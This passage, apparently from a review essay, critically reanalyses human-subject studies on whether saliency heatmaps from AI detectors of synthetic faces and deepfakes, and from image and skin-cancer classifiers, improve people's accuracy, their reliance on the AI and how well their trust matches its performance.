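The human-guided detector's CAMs were closer than the traditional detector's to the regions that participants drew themselves (a mean squared difference of 0.13, against 0.24), but they didn't improve accuracy either. This isn't very surprising, because a map of the places where people already look gives them little new information.

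Boyd and colleagues suggest that people are good with faces and can find odd features without AI. That fits the ProGAN faces, but not the StyleGAN2 faces, three quarters of which passed as real. More likely, participants looked at the red region of those faces and saw nothing wrong with it, because a heatmap doesn't show what kind of flaw to look for. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, researchers pointed out the kinds of flaws that generators leave and gave feedback after each practice face. Participants who had this training did significantly better than those without it.

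### More agreement without more accuracy

When participants saw the detector's decision and the CAM together, they generally agreed with the detector more often but were less accurate than when they saw the decision alone. Boyd and colleagues think seeing both what the AI decided and why made people more confident in its decisions, many of which were wrong.

Together, the two results imply that over-reliance increased. Accepting more of the AI's right decisions would raise both agreement and accuracy, so if agreement rises while accuracy falls, people must have accepted more of its wrong decisions, and this increase must be larger than any increase in right decisions accepted.

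For example, suppose a detector is right on 55 of 100 faces. When people see only the detector's decision, they follow 33 of the 55 right decisions and 19 of the 45 wrong ones. They agree with the detector on 52 faces and judge 59 correctly (the 33 right decisions they followed plus the 26 wrong ones they rejected). When they also see the CAM, they follow 35 right decisions and 24 wrong ones. They now agree with the detector on 59 faces but judge only 56 correctly (35 + 21).

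It is uncertain whether the CAM made things worse. Boyd and colleagues report no test of the rise in agreement, and they compared each display only with the unaided phase, not the decision alone with the decision plus CAM. One of these displays produced a significant gain and the other did not, but that doesn't establish a difference between them. A statistics blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example with similar numbers. The estimated effect is 25 in one experiment, with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), and 10 in another with the same standard error, which is not significant. The difference between the two effects is 15 with a standard error of about 14, which could easily be due to chance.

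Each display had 420 participants, and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points in the groups for which Boyd and colleagues give figures. The standard error of a difference between two displays is therefore roughly 1.1 points. The gap between 59% and 56% could be anywhere from two to four points before rounding. A two-point gap could still be due to chance, but a four-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The data therefore give some support to the idea that the CAM cancels the benefit of the decision, but they are not conclusive.

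### AIs that were right 10% or 90% of the time

Another 300 people, in six groups of 50, took part in follow-ups without heatmaps. Boyd and colleagues wanted to know whether people can sense how good an AI is, so they simulated two AIs with labels that were right 90% or 10% of the time. The first two groups were told nothing about accuracy. The other four read above each face that the AI was correct 60% or 90% of the time, which was false for two of them.

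In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and agreement.

| AI's real accuracy | Stated accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with AI | Right decisions followed | Wrong decisions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 56.6% | 47.6% | 71% | 45% |
| 90% | none | 63.2% | 62.8% | 64% | 48% |
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 63% | 45% |
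| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 59.6% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 67% | 51% |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that people tend to detect how well an AI performs even without information about its performance. Part of their evidence is that participants agreed with the good AI 15 points more often than with the bad one. But most of that gap would appear even if participants ignored the AI, because people who are right more than half the time agree more often with an accurate AI than with an inaccurate one. Someone who is right 56% of the time would agree with the good AI, which is right 90% of the time, on about 55% of faces, and with the bad AI, which is right 10% of the time, on about 45%.

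The accuracy figures are better evidence. The 90% AI raised people's accuracy by about seven points over the unaided average. If participants had given the 10% AI the same weight, their accuracy would have fallen to about 47%. It stayed at 57%, so they must have largely ignored it.

They could do this without feedback because some of the faces were easy, and an AI that calls obvious fakes real will soon look unreliable. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this way of judging an AI in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Their participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from one of three models. All three models were right 70% of the time, but they differed in how often they matched the answers that most people gave with confidence. Participants who had seen more of this agreement relied more on the model in later, harder cases, whether it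 was right or wrong.

Judging an AI by whether it agrees with you works only when your own confident answers are right. On StyleGAN2 faces, a perfect detector would have contradicted most participants. The method also seems too crude to pick up small differences in quality. In the main experiment, people agreed more with the human-guided detector than with the traditional one (60% against 50%), but the order was reversed on the subset of faces used for the follow-ups (55.8% against 57.3%).

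Stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised agreement by three to four points, whether or not the statement was true. With 50 people per group, that difference could be due to chance, but larger experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports a preregistered study with 1,994 people, again on speed dating. The stated accuracy affected how often people changed their answer to the model's, and this effect shrank after they saw how well the model performed.

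In the follow-ups by Boyd and colleagues, participants followed more of the AI's decisions, both right and wrong, when its stated accuracy was higher, but they were not clearly better at choosing which to accept. Even participants who correctly believed that the AI was right 90% of the time followed only two thirds of its right decisions. They scored 65%, but would have scored 90% by accepting every decision.

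It is also doubtful that telling participants the AI's true accuracy helped them. When the AI was 90% accurate, the statement raised participants' overall accuracy from 63.2% to 65.2%. But their accuracy on real faces fell from 73.2% to 66.1%, while their accuracy on synthetic faces rose from 58.2% to 64.7%. Overall accuracy improved only because two thirds of the faces were synthetic. With equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, it would have been 65.7% without the statement and 65.4% with it.

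### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

The weak detectors are the most serious reason to think so. A network that barely beats guessing has not learned to recognise synthetic faces, so its CAM can't reliably point to signs of generation, though maps from a better detector might. But heatmaps are also supposed to expose a bad detector, and the experiment was a fair test of that. About half of the traditional detector's decisions were wrong, and the CAMs gave participants a chance to notice that it was relying on irrelevant regions. Their answers gave no sign that they noticed, since agreement went up.

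The drawing task could also have hidden a benefit of the heatmaps. The CYBORG paper compares its annotation study with an earlier one that used the same procedure without drawing. Average accuracy was 62% with drawing and 49% without, but the participants were different people, so drawing may not explain the whole gap. If a heatmap works by making people look closely, it had less to add in an experiment that already made everyone do so. It might help more when a reader glances at a photo for two seconds. The animation is another problem, because ten shifting maps are harder to interpret than one still image.

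The use of old generators could also have hidden a benefit from heatmaps. Participants had almost no room to improve on ProGAN and StarGANv2 faces, and they could see no flaw in many StyleGAN faces. Heatmaps may help most with fakes between these extremes, but Boyd and colleagues don't report the aided results separately for each generator. The unaided scores also don't carry over to current fakes. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2% on a mix of real photographs and portraits from two 2025 image generators.

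The fixed order of the two phases matters less. Practice would have improved performance in the second phase and made every display look more helpful than it was, but the effect is probably small. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a trained group improved by 3.69 points and finished 2.79 points ahead of an untrained group that had started at a similar level, so practice would account for roughly one point. Fatigue could have hidden a small benefit, since the task took 24 minutes on average. But practice and fatigue would have affected all the displays, so neither explains why people did better with the decision alone than with the decision and a CAM.

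The lack of preregistration is unlikely to have hidden a benefit from CAMs, because researchers who choose their analyses after seeing the data are more likely to report false effects than to miss real ones. The benefit of the decision alone is therefore more doubtful than the absence of a benefit from CAMs, although p = 0.011 would still pass the usual correction for three tests. The sample was also large enough to usually detect a three-point gain from the CAM.

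## Detector scores with and without a heatmap: two deepfake experiments

The detectors that Boyd and colleagues used were little better than guessing, so their experiment couldn't show how people use heatmaps from a detector that has learned its task. Two later experiments on deepfake faces address that question more directly, but their conclusions partly conflict. Brna's master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* (2025), concluded that a heatmap protects people from a detector's mistakes. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a workshop paper from CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, reports that people who saw visual explanations often accepted wrong advice.

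### Sixty faces and an uninformative score

Brna trained two detectors on FaceForensics++, a public collection of real videos and videos with manipulated faces. On test images from the same collection, the detectors were right 92.7% and 92.4% of the time. Brna wanted to see what people do when the detector is unsure or wrong, but a random selection of those images would have contained few errors. He, his supervisor and a consultant therefore picked 30 faces for each detector, 15 real and 15 fake, and spread them evenly over five score bands. Each band had three real and three fake faces, so half of the faces that a detector had scored between 81% and 100% for "deepfake" were real.

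As a result, the detectors were wrong on half of the 60 images, and a face with a high score was no more likely to be fake than one with a low score, so participants were best off ignoring the score. Brna warned them that the detector could be imperfect, but the scores looked like any other detector's output.

After excluding incomplete, very fast and very slow responses, he had 204 participants in three randomly assigned groups:

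- 70 people saw only the face (the control group)
- 67 people also saw the detector's score, as a percentage
- 67 people saw the score and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap

For each face, participants chose "genuine" or "deepfake" and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Most were between 18 and 24, about 70% were men, and 55% had a technical education. More than 80% had never used a deepfake detection tool, but the group was probably more comfortable with technical displays than the general public.

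| | No help | Score | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, all images | 66.6% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Median accuracy, detector right | about 72% | about 78% | about 78% |
| Median accuracy, detector wrong | 60% | 52% | 57% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.294), but the results depended on whether the detector was right. When it was right, both aided groups did significantly better than the control group, by about six points. When it was wrong, the score-only group did eight points worse than the control group (p = 0.001). The score made people more likely to give the detector's answer in both cases, and because the detector was right and wrong equally often, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

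People who saw the score rejected about half of the detector's wrong verdicts, while the control group, which saw no verdicts, judged 60% of the same faces correctly. Those who saw the score would therefore have rejected more errors if they had relied on their own judgment. This casts doubt on Brna's interpretation that they could often identify and correct the detector's errors.

### Did the heatmap undo the harm?

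Brna's main claim is that the heatmap reduced the damage from wrong scores. On images with wrong scores, the score-only group did significantly worse than the control group, while the heatmap group did not. As with the displays that Boyd and colleagues tested, these results don't establish that the two aided groups differed from each other.

The median was 60% in the control group, 57% in the heatmap group and 52% in the score-only group. With groups of this size, the eight-point gap between the control and score-only groups was statistically significant, but the five-point gap between the heatmap and score-only groups was not (p = 0.170). Brna's reasoning would therefore equally support the opposite conclusion, that the heatmap did nothing, because the heatmap group was not significantly better than the score-only group.

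The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the heatmap group did as well as the control group. Showing that would take an equivalence test, in which a researcher decides beforehand the largest drop that wouldn't matter, say two points, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. Brna reports no such test, and he gives no p-value for the comparison between the two groups on wrong verdicts.

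Brna makes the same mistake when he argues that the heatmap led to more balanced decisions. Control participants recognised fakes significantly more often than real faces, with medians of 70% and 63%. The heatmap group was the only one without a significant imbalance, yet its medians were about 70% and 62%, a gap at least as large as the control group's.

The thesis also reports that confidence and performance were significantly correlated only in the heatmap group (correlation 0.269, p = 0.047). Brna infers that heatmaps helped people match their confidence to their performance. But a correlation of 0.25 in a group of the same size would not have been significant, so the other groups could have had a correlation almost as strong.

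To find out what the heatmap added, one has to compare the two aided groups directly:

| | Score | Score and heatmap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector, all images (mean) | 62.5% | 61.1% | 0.279 |
| Accuracy when the detector was wrong (median) | 52% | 57% | 0.170 |
| Confidence-weighted score when the detector was wrong (median) | −0.031 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Brna also compared correct overrides, cases where participants answered correctly even though the detector was wrong. The heatmap group had somewhat more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). This adds little to the table, which already covers accuracy when the detector was wrong.

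The published averages allow a more exact estimate of how people did when the detector was wrong. Since the detector was right on half of the images, a group's mean accuracy on wrong verdicts equals its overall accuracy minus its agreement with the detector, plus 50 points. That gives 52.3% for the score-only group and 54.8% for the heatmap group, a gain of less than one correctly judged face per person over 30 wrong verdicts. A similar calculation for right verdicts gives 77.3% and 77.0%, so the heatmap didn't make people noticeably less accurate when the detector was right.

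The 2.5-point gain has a standard error of roughly two points, if accuracy and agreement varied independently across participants. The heatmap's true effect could therefore be anything from a small loss to a gain of about six points, which would undo most of the damage. Reliably detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take about 340 people per group, five times as many as Brna had.

### The one significant difference

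The confidence-weighted score is the only direct comparison that favours the heatmap at the usual threshold. Brna designed this measure himself. An answer is worth 0 points if the person is "not at all" confident, 0.25 if "slightly" confident, and so on up to 1 if "completely" confident. He adds the points if the answer is right and subtracts them if it is wrong.

People can thus score higher by being less sure of their mistakes, without making fewer of them. The gap between the two aided groups was 0.079, about a third of one step on the confidence scale. Lower confidence in a wrong answer would still be useful even when the person doesn't catch the error, because an editor who has doubts about a photo may ask a colleague before publishing it.

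Brna's test also makes this difference look more certain than it is. For each of the 30 wrong verdicts, he averaged the scores within each group, then compared the groups image by image. Because all 30 comparisons involve the same people, a few unusually skilled participants in the heatmap group could have raised its average on many images at once, and the test would have treated each image as independent evidence. When he instead compared participants' total scores over all 60 images, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.231), although those totals also include the right verdicts, where there was less for a heatmap to correct.

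He corrected for comparing three pairs of groups, but not for testing several measures. The p-value was 0.048, so even a slight further correction would make the result non-significant.

### Low ratings and more reported reliance

After the task, participants who had seen heatmaps most often rated them "slightly" helpful, and most of the rest chose "not at all" or "moderately". Brna calls this a paradox because he believes the heatmaps improved people's decisions. But if the heatmaps changed the outcome for less than one face in thirty, the participants' ratings were about right.

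The heatmap group reported relying more on the detector than the score-only group did (p = 0.0499). Some in the heatmap group said they relied on it "very" much, while nobody in the score-only group did. Their answers don't show greater reliance, since they agreed with the detector on 61.1% of the faces, compared with 62.5% for the score-only group. Brna suggests that their reliance was better because they had more reasons for it, but he has no measurement of that. A simpler reading is that the heatmap made the detector feel like a larger part of the task. Participants with heatmaps took significantly longer over the experiment than the control group, but not significantly longer than the score-only group.

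Brna's questionnaire results suggested that heatmaps increase reliance, but his agreement measure showed no clear effect, with a slight tendency in the other direction.

### Higher accuracy without better reliance in the UK

The British experiment was larger and had a more typical group of participants. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* reports on a representative sample of 381 UK residents who judged facial images online with AI assistance. Visual explanations significantly increased both accuracy and trust, but they "failed to improve appropriate reliance on AI". Participants who saw explanations often followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. The abstract does not give the size of these effects.

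Accuracy can rise while appropriate reliance does not if researchers use a two-step measure of reliance, because it leaves out cases where a person's first answer already matches the advice. This can also happen if the accuracy gain is measured against people working without AI, who have no advice to rely on.

The finding about over-reliance and under-reliance probably describes how common the two mistakes were among people who saw explanations, not an increase in both. If explanations had made people follow more wrong advice and also reject more right advice, their accuracy would have fallen, but it rose. The finding is still evidence against the hope that explanations let people tell good advice from bad.

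The increase in trust is not evidence of better judgement either. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), participants also tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received AI guidance, people with a more positive attitude to AI did worse. Among those who received human guidance, trust in humans made no difference. This is only a correlation, and a general attitude to AI is not the same as trust in one detector, but it is a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself.

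### How far the two experiments disagree

The two experiments may agree on accuracy. In Brno, the heatmap group scored 1.1 points higher overall than the score-only group, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 3.5 points. If explanations raised accuracy by two or three points in the UK, both experiments could be measuring the same effect, and the larger one would have been more likely to detect it. Treating one significant and one non-significant result as a contradiction would repeat Brna's mistake at the level of whole studies.

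If the effects do differ, the detectors' accuracy could be the reason. Suppose a woman judges 100 faces on her own and gets 60% right, both among the faces the detector gets right and among those it gets wrong. When she then sees that the detector disagrees with her, she switches to its answer 25% of the time without an explanation and 50% of the time with one. She is equally likely to switch whether the detector is right or wrong, so the explanation makes the detector more persuasive without helping her spot its errors.

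| | Detector right on 80 faces | Detector right on 50 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answers | 60 correct | 60 correct |
| After advice without explanations | 60 + 8 − 3 = 65 | 60 + 5 − 7.5 = 57.5 |
| After advice with explanations | 60 + 16 − 6 = 70 | 60 + 10 − 15 = 55 |

The explanation gives her five more correct answers with the better detector and 2.5 fewer with the worse one, although she behaves the same way each time. Like the UK result, the first column shows higher accuracy without better reliance. In Brno, the detector was right half the time, so persuasion alone could not have raised accuracy. But persuasion can't fully explain the results, because the Brno heatmaps did not make people follow the detector more often.

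The error rate in Brna's experiment was far from typical of detectors working on familiar kinds of images. The University of Florida (2026) describes a study in which AI programs identified still pictures of deepfake faces with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. On deepfake videos, the programs performed at chance and people were right about two thirds of the time. If Brna's participants had seen an ordinary mix of images, with verdicts right 92.5% of the time, and had followed right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as before, both aided groups would have scored about 75%, compared with 92.5% if they had accepted every verdict. The heatmap's small advantage would have disappeared from the average because there would have been so few errors to catch.

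The choice of images also matters, because a heatmap can only direct people to flaws they can see. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that accuracy depended strongly on the generator, though newer ones were not always harder. They also inspected 100 faces from each generator for visible flaws. Between 20% and 50% of the faces from StyleGAN3, an older generator, had malformed teeth, but none of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 did. A red patch over the mouth could therefore lead a viewer to real evidence in some StyleGAN3 faces, but in a GPT-5 face the viewer would see ordinary teeth and might conclude that the detector was wrong. StyleGAN3 also left odd oval and diamond-shaped textures in the skin, but these are hard to see without magnification, so a coloured overlay at normal size would be little help even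 if it marked the right place.

In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, 292 UK participants judged disinformation images and then saw a detection tool's correct verdict. How realistic the image looked and how confident they were in their own judgement predicted whether they relied on the tool. People could therefore rely on the same detector, with the same explanations, to different degrees depending on whether the fakes were obvious or convincing.

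The explanations may have differed too. Brna used only Grad-CAM++, which did worse than LIME when Tsigos and colleagues tested both on the same four kinds of face manipulation. Some of the Brno heatmaps may therefore have highlighted parts of the face that had little to do with the detector's result. The UK abstract uses the broader term "visual explanations", which could include displays that show what is wrong with a region as well as where to look.

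## Whether lay users can judge a classifier's accuracy from its heatmaps

Anyone deciding how much to trust a classifier needs to know how often it is right. Developers may publish an accuracy figure, but it comes from their own test images and may not hold for other people's. A user might be able to estimate the accuracy herself by looking at a few heatmaps and checking whether the classifier responds to sensible parts of the picture. If she also learned what kinds of picture it gets wrong, she could catch errors in individual verdicts.

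Researchers test whether heatmaps help people judge a classifier by asking them to predict what it will do, rather than to judge the heatmaps. Participants in the two main experiments had a technical background. Lay users would probably do no better, so the results may overstate how well they can judge a classifier.

### Predicting whether a network will find a cat

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. They deliberately didn't train it to the highest possible accuracy, because they wanted to see whether explanations reveal a network's weaknesses. The 64 participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. They earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

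Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photos with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap beside each example. These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The 14 test photos had no maps.

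Participants who saw heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one more correct prediction per 14 photos. Some participants also saw bar charts of the network's scores, which made no significant difference.

Neither group did well. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but they could have roughly estimated it from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

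Participants did worst on the network's errors. They predicted its output correctly for 79.4% of the photos it got right, 46.9% of those where it reported an absent animal, and 36.7% of those where it missed an animal that was present. Overall, they expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photos, but it was right on 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate a system on difficult cases. But the researchers chose the share of errors, and participants could reasonably expect a working classifier to be right more often than not.

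Almost all of the benefit from the maps came on the network's errors, where an explanation ought to help, and especially on the animals it missed. Participants with maps correctly predicted 43.8% of the misses and 49.2% of the false reports, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Since the two groups were the same size, the published averages imply that participants without maps predicted about 30% and 45%. On photos the network got right, both groups scored about 79%. But only four of the photos showed a missed animal, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

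Participants did learn something from the maps. When the researchers asked which features the network responds to, 83.9% of the features named by people who had seen maps were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears. Without maps the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned background and colour more often. But it is hard to predict the network's output from these features. Knowing that a network responds to a horse's legs doesn't tell anyone how far its score will fall when tall grass hides them. The maps for animals the network missed were also nearly empty, because the maps show evidence for an animal and the network had found very little.

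### Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME compared

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested only one kind of map. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three: Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to single pixels and produces something like a line drawing. The final sample was 168 graduates in information or communication technology, and the main analyses include 166 of them. About half had never used saliency maps. Everyone had to pass a comprehension test, and after two practice rounds 96% agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps.

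Each participant saw only one kind of map. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three pictures from one category, such as ostriches, with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of pictures in that category the network classifies correctly, and predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. The researchers drew the 12 categories at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard image collection.

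| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than people shown LIME or Guided Backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions about single pictures than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the Guided Backpropagation group. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers could not have told from those ratings which kind of map helped most. When they registered the study, Kares and colleagues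 expected Guided Backpropagation to help most.

All three groups made large errors. If a network classifies 80% of a category correctly, an error of 18 points means an estimate of 62% or 98%. Someone using estimates this rough to compare two detectors could easily choose the worse one.

The study had no group without maps, so it is also unclear whether any of the maps helped. Kares and colleagues describe the error rate of 37% to 40% as only slightly better than chance (50%). But the network they used, ResNet50, classifies about three quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly. If the pictures in the study were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

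A comparison group that sees no heatmaps is important because an explanation can make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants studied a few of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. Those who had seen uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none.

Grad-CAM's advantage may also come partly from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid the Grad-CAM colours over a clearly visible photo, while the photo behind the LIME maps was faint and the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photo behind them. All groups saw the original photo above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance which part of the animal was red.

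### Mathematical scores and human results

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to choose among explanation methods by computing scores instead. Kares and colleagues scored the maps from their experiment on seven common measures. Guided Backpropagation came first on four, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one, but Guided Backpropagation was not the method that helped people most.

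Three of the seven measures are meant to test faithfulness, and they disagreed. Guided Backpropagation did best on a deletion test, while Grad-CAM did best on an insertion test, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the highlighted pixels first. Guided Backpropagation's good results are odd because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

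The researchers then tested whether people within each group estimated accuracy better for categories whose maps scored better. With seven measures for each of three kinds of map, this made 21 comparisons. Twelve were significant, but only five of these went in the expected direction. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, for example, estimates were worse for categories whose maps were more stable under small changes to the picture. The most promising measure was the share of the highlighting that falls inside a box drawn around the object. A higher share was associated with better estimates in two of the three groups.

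These results come from only 12 categories. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between categories, so it counted dozens of people's responses to the same ostrich maps as separate evidence about map quality. If the ostrich maps happened to be tidy and the network's accuracy on ostriches was close to what people usually guess, tidiness would appear to improve people's estimates. Both the expected and the reversed associations could have arisen this way. Still, no measure was associated with better estimates in all three groups, so these results do not justify replacing user studies with any of these measures.

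### Do people misread the maps, or do the maps say little about errors?

A small pilot study suggests that people may misread explanations without noticing. The developers of a LIME variant that fits a decision tree instead of a linear model tested both versions on eight people, six of whom had a machine learning background. Participants saw explanations of pictures containing several objects and answered questions such as how the presence of a cat affects the network's confidence that there is a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree version, yet all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree version difficult or very difficult. The developers suspect that people misinterpreted LIME and were overconfident. The evidence is weak because the study had so few participants, and LIME was not designed to answer questions about how objects affect one another.

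The other possibility is that heatmaps contain little information about errors, in which case no amount of skill would help. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human viewers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital and at two others, in the USA and Vietnam. For each map, they measured how concentrated the highlighting was in a relevant region of the chest, which a sensible viewer would probably check too.

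Adding this measure barely improved an error detector based on the network's own confidence, raising its AUC by at most 0.011 (guessing scores 0.5). For one of the two networks, the relation between well-placed highlighting and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another, so a doctor who had learned to trust well-placed maps at the first would have been misled at the second.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, and a person might notice something the number leaves out. X-rays also differ from news photos. But their result makes it less likely that training people to read heatmaps would solve the problem, at least when the display already includes a confidence score.

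### Five introductions to a skin-cancer classifier

If people can't judge a classifier's accuracy from its heatmaps, developers could tell them about its strengths and weaknesses in advance. One way is to state an accuracy figure, which had modest effects in the experiments on faces and speed dating. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried examples and warnings in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Their preregistered online study had 418 UK participants, recruited to match the population by sex, age and region, although two thirds had a university degree.

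Participants judged the output of a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. For each of 15 cases they saw a fixed panel with four parts:

- a close-up photograph of the skin
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which was low when the case was unlike those the classifier had learned from
- a saliency map, together with an outline of the lesion drawn by human experts

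Everyone first learned how the panel works and what doctors look for in a suspicious mole, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The rest of the introduction depended on the participant's group:

| Group | Additional material |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
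| Limitations | As full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo can greatly change the scores and the map |

The researchers also made five sets of 15 cases and assigned each participant to one. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, an unconfident one, and cases in which parts of the panel conflicted, such as a melanoma score of 98 and a map that matched the experts' outline, but a reliability score of only 11. They chose nine cases in each set at random, but ensured that every set had both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of error. The classifier's accuracy therefore varied from set to set.

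For each case, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who best estimated accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus. Before and after the task, everyone also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.

### Calibration as a gap between two numbers

Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between a person's judgement and the classifier's measured performance. They measured performance in several ways, including the classifier's overall accuracy and its results on the cases the person had seen.

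Suppose a set contains five melanomas and ten harmless moles. The classifier catches three of the melanomas and clears eight of the moles, so its accuracy is 11 out of 15, or 73%. Its recall, the share of melanomas it caught, is 60%. A participant whose trust ratings average 70 is 3 points away from the accuracy but 10 points away from the recall. How well calibrated she is depends on which of the two her ratings are compared with. It isn't obvious which one people should match, though someone worried about a mole might care most about recall.

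Because this method compares averages over the whole set, it can't show whether people trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones. Participants also didn't have to diagnose anything, so the study didn't measure reliance.

### Did the warning improve calibration?

Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the limitations introduction reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of single cases. The limitations group differed significantly from the low-information group on three of six benchmarks for trust and on four of six for estimated accuracy. The researchers call this effect reliable in the abstract but call the differences inconsistent in the discussion, and the second description seems fairer.

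Despite the warning, the limitations group gave higher trust ratings than the low-information group, by 6.3 points on a 100-point scale (73.1 against 66.8), and its accuracy estimates were 5.9 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for background differences such as a general tendency to trust AI, the gaps were 5.7 and 5.6 points. The same adjustment reduced the gap on the trust questionnaire from 6.8 points to 4.4, and it was no longer significant. Perhaps people trust a system more when its makers are open about its faults, or a fuller introduction makes any system look more professional.

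These comparisons can't separate the two explanations, because the limitations group also saw two examples that the low-information group didn't. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison, since it saw the same kind of examples without the demonstration of rotated and blurred photos. The limitations group's trust was about two points higher than this group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The study therefore gives little evidence that the warning affected trust. The examples alone had no clear effect either, and it made no difference whether they showed the classifier at its best or at its most uncertain.

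The introductions may also have had less influence than they would in practice because everyone, including the low-information group, could browse sample predictions before the task.

### The cases mattered, but perhaps not through learning

The set of cases explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. On average, it explained 30.6% of the variation for trust and 33.1% for estimated accuracy, while the introductions added 3.2% and 3.1%. For the questionnaire, the set of cases explained 12.4% and the introductions added 1.5%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

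Much of this difference could come from the arithmetic. Suppose every participant gives an average rating of 70, whichever set they see. If the classifier's recall is 75% on one set and 50% on another, the gaps between rating and recall are 5 and 20 points. The set of cases then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though no participant noticed anything about the classifier.

The ratings are better evidence because they don't incorporate the benchmark. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings and 6.8% in accuracy estimates, and the introductions added 5.4% and 5.0%, so the two had similar effects on this measure. The effect of the case set may not come from people noticing errors, since the sets also differed in the scores on the panel, and a run of high reliability scores could raise trust whether or not the predictions were right.

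The study also found no evidence that participants became better calibrated over the 15 cases. It can't rule out improvement, because the researchers couldn't get reliable estimates when they modeled how calibration changed over time. Participants' trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the whole task, but this trend was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the introductions.

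It isn't surprising that calibration didn't improve, because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. They could judge the classifier only by their own impression of each photo and by whether the parts of the panel agreed. A reader who runs news photos through a detector is usually in the same position. Fact-checkers who later find out where a photo came from could learn more about the detector's accuracy, but this experiment didn't test that.

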